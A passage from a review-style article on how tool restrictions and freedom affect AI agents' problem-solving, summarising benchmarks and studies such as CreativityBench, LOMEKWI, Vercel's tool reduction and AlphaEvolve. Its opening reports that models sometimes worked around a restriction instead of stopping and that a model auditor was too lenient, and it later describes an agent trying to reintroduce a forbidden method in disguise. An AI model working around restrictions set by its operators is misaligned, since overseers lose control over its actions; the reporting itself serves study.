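Asking a model to check the work is only a partial safeguard. A model acting as auditor disagreed with the rule-based scoring 40 times and was too lenient in 29 of those cases. A short program that searches the code for a banned library's name is more reliable. Agents with access to live systems need firmer limits, since Anthropic reported that its models had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026).

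### Finding another use for an object

Withholding a tool avoids the problem of obedience because the agent can't use it. The agent has to make do with what is left, perhaps using something for a purpose it was not made for. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CreativityBench* with about 14,000 household problems. They first used GPT-5.2 to build a catalogue of nearly 4,000 objects, listing each object's parts, the properties of each part and its possible uses. A key, for example, has a hard, narrow tip that can cut open a sealed box.

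They then chose a use from the catalogue, had GPT-5.2 write a situation that called for it, and added 3, 6, 9 or 12 other objects as distractions. A language model checked that none of these offered a better solution. The model being tested saw every object and its properties, and had to name the right object, the right part and how to use it.

On average, ten models picked the right object 51 per cent of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19 per cent of the time. Qwen3 32B did best, with 62 and 26 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 52 and 18 per cent, even though it had written the tasks. Gains from size soon levelled off. In the Qwen3 family, the score for object and part rose from 19 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 25 at 14 billion and 26 at 32 billion. Nearly every model did worse on unusual uses than on common ones, which counts against the idea that a missing tool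 brings out rare ideas.

When models had to inspect objects one at a time, as an agent might, they did much worse. On a sample of the tasks, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 25 to 7 per cent and GPT-5.2's from 14 to 8. Most models inspected only a few objects before answering, and GPT-5.2 averaged fewer than three. In only 8 per cent of its wrong answers had GPT-5.2 inspected the right object. The models could have inspected more objects but settled on an early guess, as people do when they follow the path of least resistance.

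The low scores probably understate how many workable ideas the models produced, because the test accepts only one answer per problem. Another language model rated the practicality of each proposal out of 5. GPT-5.2's proposals averaged 4.39 when it chose the expected object and part, and 4.30 when it chose a different object. For Qwen3 32B, the averages were 3.23 and 2.69. GPT-5.2 might well score higher than Qwen if any practical answer counted. The rating model chose the official solution in over 95 per cent of direct comparisons, but those comparisons were not neutral, because it had read a written argument for that solution.

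The study also had no condition in which the ordinary tool was available, so it shows how well models improvise but not whether losing the tool makes them more inventive.

### When the old method still works

The opposite arrangement leaves the usual method in place and adds a better one that the agent has to discover. If the channelling view is right, having the usual method available should make the agent less likely to discover the better one. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses this arrangement. The agent is in a vault with nine to eleven locked doors. Each time it examines a door, it receives a random key, often one it already has, and one of several kinds of shard. The agent isn't told that combining the right two kinds of shard builds a machine that produces the key to any door.

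The agent can also ignore the shards and keep examining doors until it has every key. With n doors, this takes on average

n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) + n

actions, where the last n is for opening the doors. For ten doors the total is about 39, and the agent may use 47, so the slow method is risky but feasible.

A single success rate would hide how the agent escaped. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues therefore split it up:

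success = C × R × E + G

C is the chance that the agent ever holds the right shards, R the chance that it then builds the machine, E the chance that it wins after building it, and G the chance that it wins without the machine. Larger models generally won more often, but they did not always build the machine more often. Claude Opus built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku, and Qwen3.5 27B less often than the 4B version. These larger models had a lower R, meaning they were less likely to build the machine once they had the right shards. That was not always a mistake, since the slow method is the better choice with some combinations of doors and shards.

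A second experiment makes the reason clearer. Models had to solve a long division problem and could call any of 4 to 20 tools with meaningless names. One tool returned the answer, and the others returned "no result". The prompt said only that the tools existed.

| Qwen3.5 | Chance of finding the right tool | Problems solved by hand, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.29 | 35 |
| 27B | 0.02 | 157 |

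The larger model rarely tried a tool because it could do the division itself, while the smaller one usually couldn't, so it experimented. Ignoring a row of unlabelled buttons is sensible for a model that can already do the division, though Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognise a tool. The result does support the idea that a reliable method discourages exploration. An agent that is good at the usual repair for a login page may be the least likely to look for another.

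However, failing with the old method was not enough to make a model search for a new one. Qwen3 32B solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it kept trying to, and its chance of finding the right tool was only 0.06. This counts against the channelling view, which assumes that an agent will look for another method when its usual one doesn't work.

When one sentence was added to the prompt to tell the model that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which, the chance of finding that tool rose from 0.02 to 0.60 for Qwen3.5 27B and from 0.06 to 0.85 for Qwen3 32B. With the greeting cards, it was unclear whether the required noun helped by ruling out the usual rhymes or by suggesting new ones. Here the added sentence ruled nothing out, so a suggestion was enough, at least when a better option existed and the builder knew about it. For a solution that nobody has thought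 of, the builder could say only that one might exist, which is a much weaker hint.

### Blocking each route that works

Park, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Path*, came closest to banning the usual method for an agent that acts over many steps. They wrote ten text-based scenarios in the style of escape rooms, with 56 routes to success in total. In one, the agent must deal with a beehive. It can put on protective clothing and remove the nest, calm the bees with smoke from a burning newspaper, call experts whose number is on a flyer, or lure the swarm to a tree. The agent gets four attempts at each scenario, and any route that has already worked is closed on later attempts.

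Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 30 of the 56 routes, the most of the eight models. GPT-5.4 found 27, and the two weakest models found 7 each. Four graduate students found about 45 on average under the same rules. The students had some advantage, because the agents could refer back to only their last ten steps, while a person can remember an idea that failed an hour ago.

In one transcript of a laundry scenario, Claude faced a rusty gate and was no longer allowed to loosen the latch with detergent. It considered or tried using a metal pipe, a trolley, a coin and a rolling basket on the same gate, then decided to coat the pipe in detergent to make "a lubricated pipe". All of these ideas involved forcing or greasing the gate, and the last was an attempt to bring back the forbidden method in another form. Park and colleagues found that when one principle stopped working, every model they tested kept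 applying it with different objects, much as Ward's students kept the hammer for aliens without hands.

The builder therefore faces a difficult choice about how broad to make the ban. If only detergent is forbidden, the agent can still use any other lubricant. Forbidding all work on the gate might push the agent towards another exit, but it would also rule out any good way of opening the gate.

Park and colleagues also tested a remedy. Their software records failures for each object. When enough attempts on one object have failed, it prompts the model for two to four possible actions, showing it the surroundings and the available items but hiding the goal and the earlier failures. It then shows the model the goal and the failures and has it choose one of the actions.

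| Routes found, out of 56 | Ordinary agent | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 38 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 29 |

In one scenario, infected people blocked the entrance to a laboratory. GPT-5.4 had sprayed them with a fire extinguisher, which scattered them only briefly. With the remedy, it proposed making a firebomb from a bottle, solvent and cloth, and the firebomb cleared the entrance.

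For GPT-5.4, the record of failures alone raised the total from 27 to 33, so about half the gain came from better memory. The rest came from generating ideas without seeing the goal. This fits the finding from Finke's line of research that learning the goal late helps. An agent repairing a login page must know its goal from the start, but its software could hide that goal for one step when the agent gets stuck.

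The remedy also made runs longer. GPT-5.4 went from about 26 steps per attempt to 40, and some of its extra routes may come from those extra steps. The evidence for the remedy is stronger for Claude, which found 41 routes using 33 steps with the remedy, compared with 37 routes using about 44 steps with a rival method that encouraged broader exploration. The rule for closing routes was the same with and without the remedy, so the ban alone does not explain Claude's rise from 30 routes to 41.

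## Whether agents do better with few tools or many

Builders sometimes take tools away from an agent because they expect it to work better without them, not because they want it to improvise. Some use the slogan "bash is all you need". Bash is a program that accepts typed commands and can run almost any other program on the computer.

### The length of the list and what it allows

Restricting an agent's tools can mean giving it fewer tools or reducing its action space, the set of steps it can take. An agent whose only tool is a command line can still search and edit files, and write and run programs. An agent with fifty tools that each look up one kind of customer record can only look up records, so its action space is much smaller even though it has more tools.

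In the login repair, removing the editing tool shortens the tool list by one, but an agent with a command line can still rewrite the file and make almost any repair it could make before. The argument from unforeseen solutions therefore applies only when the action space shrinks. When the action space stays the same, a shorter list can only change which steps the agent is likely to take and how many resources they use.

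### A claim based on five queries

*We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from the web hosting company Vercel, makes the most striking claim for giving agents few tools. Vercel has an internal agent that turns employees' questions about company data into database queries. The company replaced most of the agent's specialised tools with a command line and reported that the success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

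| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the published code | 17 | 2 |
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 275 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

The rise in success comes from a single query, since the old agent succeeded on four of five and the new one on all five. If both agents had a true success rate of 90%, this result would still occur about one time in five. The figures for effort are also doubtful. The old agent reportedly averaged about 12 steps, but the query it failed took 100, which alone would bring the average over five queries to at least 20.

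Vercel also changed much more than the number of tools. Some of the old tools, such as GenerateAnalysisPlan and FinalizeQueryPlan, pushed the agent through a set procedure, and Vercel had added long prompts and chosen in advance what the agent could read. The new agent itself read the files that describe the data. In Vercel's words, "The model makes better choices when we stop making choices for it." That is an argument against constraining the method, and the same agent with many tools and no set procedure might have done just as well. Vercel adds that the change worked only because those files were already clear and well organised.

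The harness can also affect token use more than the tools do. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as a minimal harness called pi on the same workload, although neither had an external catalogue of tools. The figure for Claude Code comes from only two runs, but a gap that large could easily hide the effect of adding or removing a few tools.

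### When a database works better

Vercel later published a test of the slogan with less favorable results. Ankur Goyal of Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI systems, ran the test at Vercel's invitation. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) asked agents questions about records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. A simple question was how many open reports mentioned security. A harder task was to find bugs that one person had reported and another later claimed to have fixed.

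| Agent's tools | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Command line | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| Simple file search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

All three agents had very few tools, so the differences between them depend on how well the tools suited the job rather than on how many there were. A single database query can count every report that mentions security, whereas the agent with a command line had to work through a large collection of files.

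Part of the gap came from faults in the tool and the test. Some commands timed out because the software was slow to inspect 68,000 files, and the agent did not know how the files were organised. Five questions had wrong or ambiguous reference answers, and the command-line agent sometimes lost marks for finding valid results that the reference answers missed, much as the airline agent did. Goyal reports that the gap narrowed considerably after repairs to both.

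An agent with both a command line and a database was the most reliable. In repeated tests it was consistently right, while an agent with only the database occasionally made mistakes. The combined agent queried the database and then checked the result by searching the files, which used about twice as many tokens as the database alone.

The two results are easier to reconcile because Vercel's new agent resembled Goyal's combined agent more than his command-line agent. Vercel describes it as having a single tool, but the published code gives it a command line and a tool for running database queries, so it could explore the files that described the data and then query the data itself.

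### The same abilities in different packages

Neither company's test kept the action space constant. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, came close. It tested agents on 65 software problems from 25 projects. Three models attempted each problem ten times with each of six sets of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs.

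| Set of tools | What the agent had |
|---|---|
| Command line | bash only |
| Simple tools | bash, plus separate tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files |
| Plain-language search | bash, plus a helper that looks for code matching a description |
| Python | blocks of Python code only |
| Hypothesis tracker | bash, plus a tool for recording guesses and confidence in them |
| Scratchpad | bash, plus a tool for writing notes |

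None of the additions let the agent do anything new. The search helper, for instance, was another copy of the same model using ordinary bash commands. The researchers inspected 100 of the Python actions and found that 97 did things the agents could already do from the command line.

Success rates were similar with all six sets, but consistency was not. Xu and colleagues measured the chance that several attempts at the same problem would all succeed. If an agent solves a problem in c of its n attempts, the chance that k attempts picked at random all succeeded is

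C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts scores 56/252, or about 0.22, for groups of five. Only the simple tools improved consistency for all three models.

| Chance that nine attempts all succeed | Command line | Simple tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.020 | 0.094 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 |

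The weakest model, Qwen, gained the most from the simple tools. Its errors in handling files and commands fell from about 3.1 per run with only a command line to about 1.2 with the simple tools. Many of the command-line errors were broken edits or malformed commands. The longer list of tools helped because each tool was harder to misuse than a free-form command.

The simple tools were less efficient for stronger models. Claude tended to combine several operations in one command, and separate tools split that work into more turns. The model receives the agent's whole history on every turn, so Claude's input grew by 20 per cent. Qwen combined fewer operations to begin with and wasted fewer turns on errors when using the simple tools, so its input fell by 32 per cent.

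Python's strength, by contrast, was that a single block of code can search several files, change one and test the result. Combining steps this way saves work only if the model can write the combined code correctly. Average steps fell from 77 to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Claude. But Qwen also became less consistent, with its chance of nine successes in a row falling from 0.020 to 0.002.

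### Ordinary tools, a command line or code

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested newer models in two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent worked with three sets of tools: its ordinary tools; a command line and file-reading tools but no file-editing tools; and a single tool that runs Python and bash code. The agents attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to existing software, three times with each set.

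The table compares the code-only agents with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper.

| Task and agent | Change in cost | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 |
| Computing, Codex | −6.7% (may be chance) | +2.5 |
| Repairs, Claude Code | +14.4% (may be chance) | −1.7 |
| Repairs, Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 74 to 95 per cent of tasks had the same outcome in all nine runs. If an agent could solve a task with one set of tools, it could usually solve it with the others.

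The costs are harder to explain with one rule. On repairs, Claude wrote about 40 per cent more output with the code tool, probably because it had to write a script for every edit. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it failed to solve with at least one set of tools. On tasks it solved with all three sets, the difference was only 4 per cent. Codex saved money on the same repairs by combining several lookups in one script and printing only part of what it found.

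The restriction on Codex was weaker than the one on Claude. Codex's editing tool couldn't be switched off, so the researchers told Codex in the prompt not to use it. Codex almost always complied, but it could have found other ways to imitate the tool. This matters less here because the aim wasn't to stop the agent from editing files, which it could still do with the code tool.

### Strong models and weak ones

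An earlier Microsoft study suggests that dedicated tools help less as models improve. In *Lita*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple coding agent with tools for editing, searching, running commands, thinking and planning, and compared it with a version that had only a command line. They tested both on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in existing software.

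| Tasks solved (%) | Polyglot, full set | Polyglot, terminal only | SWE-bench, full set | SWE-bench, terminal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.8 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.6 | 73.3 | 35.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 89.5 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.4 | 98.7 | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.5 | 97.8 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 62.6 | 55.2 |

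On Polyglot, the Claude models did slightly better with only a terminal and the GPT models did worse. Dai and colleagues conclude that a terminal can be enough for strong models, while weaker ones need dedicated tools. GPT-5 does not fit that pattern well, since it was as strong as the Claude models with the full set of tools but lost 6.5 points with only a terminal. On the real bugs, every model did worse with only a terminal.

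Even the small gains for Claude are uncertain. The paper's main table of Polyglot results lists scores of 98.7, 97.8 and 96.4 per cent for the full agent with the three Claude models, but this comparison lists the same scores for the terminal-only version. If the main table is right, the dedicated tools did not lower Claude's scores.

There is better evidence that the gap between agents with few tools and agents with many shrinks as models get stronger. On SWE-bench, the terminal-only agent solved about half as many bugs as the full agent with the two GPT models, but only 7 to 12 per cent fewer with the Claude models. The trend continues in the newer models that Yang and colleagues tested, where the differences in success were too small to distinguish from chance.

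All these coding agents kept a tool that could run almost anything. *InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) took that tool away for security, because model-written code could leak or corrupt private data. The agents had to answer questions about tables using 100 narrow tools, such as one that averages a column and one that filters rows. For comparison, the same models also answered the questions by writing Python.

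The strongest models did almost as well with the narrow tools as with Python on easy questions, but much worse on hard ones. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 94.0 per cent of the hard questions with Python and 69.6 per cent with the tools. Many weaker models did much worse with the tools on easy questions too. Qwen3 1.7B fell from 86.4 to 65.5 per cent on easy questions and from 46.9 to 7.5 per cent on hard ones. The comparison favours Python somewhat, because K and colleagues kept only questions on which several models' Python programs had agreed.

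Most of the failed questions could be solved with the narrow tools. When the researchers showed two models a correct Python program as a hint, at least one of them solved 85.1 per cent of the hard questions using only the tools. Long chains of calls were probably a larger problem. Hard questions took the better models about 16 calls on average, and if each call has a 98 per cent chance of being right, all 16 will be right only 72 per cent of the time. A Python program can carry out the same calculation in one go. The best model also reached its 40-turn limit on 15 per cent of hard questions. Moreau and Dahl's finding about time pressure suggested a similar risk for agents with few tools and few turns.

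### Why a shorter list can also hurt

K and colleagues also shortened the list of narrow tools. For each question with a known solution, they gave the model only the tools that the solution used.

| Correct answers (%) | Easy, needed tools only | Easy, all 100 | Hard, needed tools only | Hard, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.0 | 98.3 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 90.1 | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
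| Qwen3 30B | 87.6 | 93.7 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| xLAM 3B | 56.0 | 46.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| xLAM 1B | 42.8 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The small models did better with the short list, as one would expect if a long list confuses them. The large models generally did better with all 100 tools, even though the short list always contained every tool needed for one correct solution.

The short list left each model with little beyond that solution. A model that started another way might lack the next tool it needed, and might also lack a tool for checking the column names after a mistake. This is a small-scale version of the argument from unforeseen solutions. Someone who knew one good solution chose the tools to fit it, and capable models did worse even though that solution was still available. However, the researchers measured only accuracy, so they did not show that the models with all 100 tools used different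 solutions.

For an agent repairing a login page, the equivalent would be to allow only the tools used in last month's successful repair. This might help a weak model, but it could prevent a strong one from making a repair it would otherwise have found.

### How long lists cause errors

An agent with many tools has to find the right one. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tested this with 370 tools. A search program ranked the tools for each request and showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the top few, from which it had to choose exactly one. Its overall success is a product of two chances:

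success = chance that the list includes the right tool × chance that the model then picks it

A longer list raises one chance and lowers the other.

| Tools shown | List includes the right tool | Model picks it when present | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

For the middle row, a small program decided how many tools to show Claude for each request. Claude made fewer wrong choices from these shorter lists, but showing it five tools still gave slightly better results overall. With only 120 requests, the difference of 1.6 points amounts to two requests.

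The fall from 93.1 to 87.1 per cent probably overstates the confusion that extra tools cause. A short list tends to include the right tool only when the request is easy to match, so the two percentages cover different requests. A fairer comparison uses the 78 requests for which the search program ranked the right tool first, because every list then included it. Claude chose the right tool every time from a list of one and 94.9 per cent of the time from a list of five, so the extra choices caused about four mistakes.

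The test also let the model choose only once. An agent that calls the wrong tool can usually detect that the result is useless and call another, so the same mistake may waste a turn rather than make it fail the whole task.

Long tool lists also take up space in the prompt. Repantis and colleagues put a typical tool description at about 200 tokens, so 100 tools would use 20,000 tokens before the agent had read the task. The models in *InData* had room for 32,768 tokens in all. K and colleagues think prompt length is one reason small models did so badly with the full list.

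### Familiar tools

People who favour the command line also argue that models know it well because so much of their training text contains code and commands. But a model can know how to write a complicated command without knowing when a simpler tool would be better. Goyal found that models' knowledge of the command line was real but did not guarantee good answers. His command-line agent chained specialised programs together in ways that are rare in agents' usual work, yet it was right only about half the time.

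A tool's input format can matter more than whether the agent has the tool at all. Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Polyglot exercises with two versions of an editing tool. One required a block of text in a format that marks which lines to remove and add, and the other replaced one piece of text with another. GPT-4o solved 19.8 per cent of the exercises with the first and 45.8 per cent with the second. It solved 38.7 per cent with only a terminal, so the first version was worse than having no editing tool. Stronger models handled both formats, much as they handle required output formats better.

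If removing a tool improves an agent's performance, the tool may have been badly designed, and a better version might have helped more than removing it did.

### Whether more tools lead to more varied solutions

Most of these studies provide little evidence about useful novelty, because they measured only agents' success and resource use. Many also left the action space almost unchanged, so they removed very few possible solutions.

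| Study | Did the action space change? | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Yes, the new agent could run commands | success, time and cost |
| Goyal | Yes, the agents had different abilities | accuracy, time and cost |
| Xu and colleagues | Hardly | success, consistency, cost, and variety of files read and repairs written |
| Yang and colleagues | Hardly | success and cost |
| Dai and colleagues | Hardly | success and cost |
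| K and colleagues | Yes, both without Python and with the short list | accuracy |
| Repantis and colleagues | Yes, the model could not choose hidden tools | choice of the right tool |

Yang and colleagues found that changing an agent's set of tools rarely changes whether its answer passes the tests. They conclude that the tools affect how an agent reaches its answer but not the answer itself, which is more than their data show.

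Xu and colleagues did compare the solutions themselves. They first looked at which files an agent read in repeated attempts at the same problem. For each pair of attempts, they calculated what share of the files read in either attempt had been read in only one. Plain-language search raised this share for all three models, including by 19 per cent for Qwen and 21 per cent for Kimi. The agents phrased their searches in more varied ways than they did when typing bash commands. They also found more of the files that successful attempts tended to use, and more irrelevant ones.

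Yet the agents' repairs were almost as alike as before. One reason may be that a bug often has only one sensible repair, especially when hidden tests check for a particular result. The researchers also measured the similarity of the code, which is only a rough guide to whether two repairs use the same idea. But the search tool did no better on tasks with more room for invention. When agents had to add a new feature to a program instead of repairing a bug, plain-language search increased the variety of files they read by only 2.7 per cent for Qwen and 0.6 per cent for Kimi.

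In one case, Qwen's, the simple tools for editing and searching clearly made repairs much less varied. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a drop in broken edits, which had accidentally made the repairs Qwen wrote without the tools look different from each other.

The hypothesis tracker, the most direct attempt to make agents consider alternatives, let them record several explanations for a bug and return to them later. In most runs, the agents either ignored the tool or recorded a single explanation at the start and confirmed it at the end.

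## Whether freer agents find better solutions

A software bug often has only one sensible fix, so an agent repairing it has little chance to use its freedom. Machine learning competitions leave more choices open. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, entrants receive data, train a model by any method they like and submit predictions, which software scores. If tight constraints are what keep agents from useful novelty, agents in these competitions should find unusual methods that score well.

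### Ten competitions with a free choice of method

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, ran agents on ten past Kaggle competitions, with tasks such as recognising diseased cassava leaves and grading essays. They used GPT-5 and a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, in two agent frameworks, AIDE and AIRA-Dojo. A framework is the software that decides which earlier solution the model works on next. Each run lasted up to eight hours and ten episodes. An episode started with a new plan and ended when the agent's code ran and earned a valid score.

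They measured novelty in both of Boden's senses. For psychological novelty, GPT-5 compared each episode with all earlier ones in the same run and rated it from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). On 300 episodes, its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the judgements of three trained people. For historical novelty, software found the solutions closest to the agent's among the 877 to 3,747 that people had posted publicly for the same competition. GPT-5 then rated how far the agent's approach differed from these, again from 0 to 4.

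They measured usefulness separately, as

impact = (agent's score − sample entry's score) / (best human score − sample entry's score)

so an agent that only matches the sample entry gets 0 and one that matches the winner gets 1.

| Solutions | Average historical novelty (0 to 4) | Runs good enough for a medal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 | 21.25% |
| Qwen3 32B in AIDE | 0.84 | 10.85% |
| Gold-medal human solutions | 0.74 | all, by selection |
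| Silver-medal human solutions | 0.52 | all, by selection |
| Bronze-medal human solutions | 0.29 | all, by selection |

GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of gold medallists, but fewer than a quarter of its runs would have won any medal. Psychological novelty fell during the runs for every agent, and faster than for human entrants. In Qwen's written reasoning, the share of passages that considered a fundamentally different approach fell from about 75 to 25 per cent. In one run on the cassava leaf task, GPT-5 reached the top score for historical novelty in its fourth episode, then kept refining that method and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

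Bhushan and colleagues conclude that agents can reach new regions of the solution space but can't turn this into better results. But the comparison with people exaggerates the gap. Every human solution in the table had won a medal, while the agents' averages include their failures. The medallists also posted their solutions after the competitions ended, when they could borrow from other published solutions, which would make their own less novel. A fairer test would compare the novelty of GPT-5's 17 medal-standard runs with that of its 63 others.

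The novelty score is also a poor measure of value. When the researchers scored agents' solutions against human solutions to a different competition, the average was 2.39, well above GPT-5's 1.42. They take this as reassurance that GPT-5 wasn't merely producing irrelevant work. But it also means an agent can easily get a high score by solving the wrong problem.

Their other evidence is that changes in novelty from one episode to the next had almost no correlation with changes in impact (−0.02 for GPT-5). That correlation would miss an idea that starts badly but improves with later work, so they followed up 92 episodes with high novelty and low impact. The agents later refined 87 per cent of these solutions, with a median gain of zero. This is evidence against delayed success, although selecting for low impact excluded any new ideas that had worked immediately.

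The study can't show whether constraints suppress useful novelty, because every agent was free to choose its method and there was no tightly constrained group for comparison. The closest it came to varying constraints was a test of three search strategies in AIRA-Dojo. The greedy strategy always builds on the best solution so far, while the other two can return to weaker ones. After a few episodes, all three produced similar novelty and scores, with the greedy strategy scoring slightly higher. The freedom to return to weaker solutions brought no benefit, though the test covered only three competitions with four runs each.

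The models are also old. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and only 45 per cent of its attempts ran successfully. An unusual method produces no result if the agent can't get it to work, so a model that programs better might succeed with more of the same unusual methods.

### Telling an agent to repeat itself

An earlier study did vary the constraint. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, first analysed 11,000 runs by six models on 75 Kaggle competitions. They recorded which kind of machine learning model each agent planned to use in its first five ideas, and measured the breadth of these choices as

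H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of ideas that used each kind. An agent that divides its ideas equally among four kinds scores 2 bits, and one that divides them among sixteen scores 4. Breadth correlated with winning medals at 0.57. But the three strongest models were also the three broadest, so breadth could be a by-product of skill.

They then ran an experiment with DeepSeek R1 on 22 competitions, with ten runs each. The ordinary agent saw descriptions of its earlier drafts and was instructed to try something different. The other version was prompted to come up with similar ideas.

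| Runs that won a medal (%) | Ordinary agent | Told to propose similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Tree search | 47.0 | 38.6 |

The instruction to repeat earlier ideas constrained the agents' method and hurt their performance, as the suppression view predicts. About half the loss came from two competitions on text normalisation (rewriting text in a standard form), where the constrained agents kept trying to use a language model called T5 and running out of time. Ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, then succeeded with something else. Trying different methods kept them from depending on one they couldn't implement, but nothing suggests that it led them to a better method than people already knew.

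In an experiment reported in the study's appendix, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed all the encouragement to vary ideas from the prompt but did not ask for similar ones. The agent still won medals in 44 to 46 per cent of runs, whatever the temperature, about as often as the ordinary agent. The comparison is rough because these runs were separate from the main experiment, but it suggests that the drop in performance came from asking for similar ideas and that encouraging variety helped very little.

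Encouraging agents to be bolder can backfire. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), an agent that repeatedly refined its product ideas to make them bolder ended up with much less varied ones, while adding functional constraints to the prompt increased variety.

Researchers also disagree about how long an agent should keep exploring. *FML-bench* (2025) reported that, for a given language model, agents that explored more widely tended to do better. A successor, *FML-bench* (2026), controlled the comparison better by giving six agents the same code editor and experiment software on 18 research tasks. It found that success correlated with settling on a direction early and exploring around it, but not with the variety of solutions. Both findings are correlations. They are consistent with Audran-Reiss's experiment if an agent needs a few different first drafts, in case one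 fails, and then does best by concentrating on one direction.

An agent gains little from the freedom to come up with good ideas if it can't carry them out. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave a GPT-4o agent ideas from leading papers and top competitors, and the agent's results did not consistently improve, so bad ideas were not the only obstacle.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Two systems from Google DeepMind have produced solutions that were both historically new and useful. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, FunSearch. In FunSearch, a language model repeatedly rewrites one function inside an otherwise fixed program, such as a program that constructs a mathematical object. An evaluator scores each version, and the software includes the better ones in the model's next prompt.

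Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that gives the model much more to rewrite. It works as follows:

1. The user writes an evaluator. If the aim is to find the largest possible network with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program, checks that its network has the property and returns the network's size.
2. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the blocks of code that the model may change. Everything else stays fixed.
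3. The software picks one stored program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
4. The model proposes changes in a set format that gives the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
5. The evaluator tries the new program on easy tests first, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones.
6. The software stores the program with its score, then returns to step 3. It keeps some varied programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't narrow too soon.

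| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may rewrite | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | hundreds of lines across a file, in any language |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
| Proposals needed | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small | among the strongest of their time |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied twice, his method multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years.

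Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent, though some of the gains were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Still, these results go further than those of AutoML-Zero, which mostly rediscovered known techniques.

### How much to fix

Only one of AlphaEvolve's published tests varied how much of the program was fixed. On the matrix problem, the model did clearly worse when it could rewrite only the loss function, the formula that measures how far a candidate is from a correct answer, than when it could rewrite the whole file. The full search had reached its improvements through 15 successive changes, including changes to the loss function, the starting values and the optimiser, which adjusts a candidate step by step. Someone who had fixed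 the optimiser because it was standard would have ruled out this series of changes without knowing it.

This is better evidence than most that tight constraints suppress useful novelty, because the two searches differed only in what the model was allowed to change. But it comes from a single problem, with three runs for each target.

In the same set of tests, the free search also produced much worse results when the software gave the model the original program every time instead of the best ones so far. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) hid the numerical scores from the model but kept showing it the highest-scoring programs, and performance hardly changed. The evaluator seems to help mainly by determining which programs the model sees.

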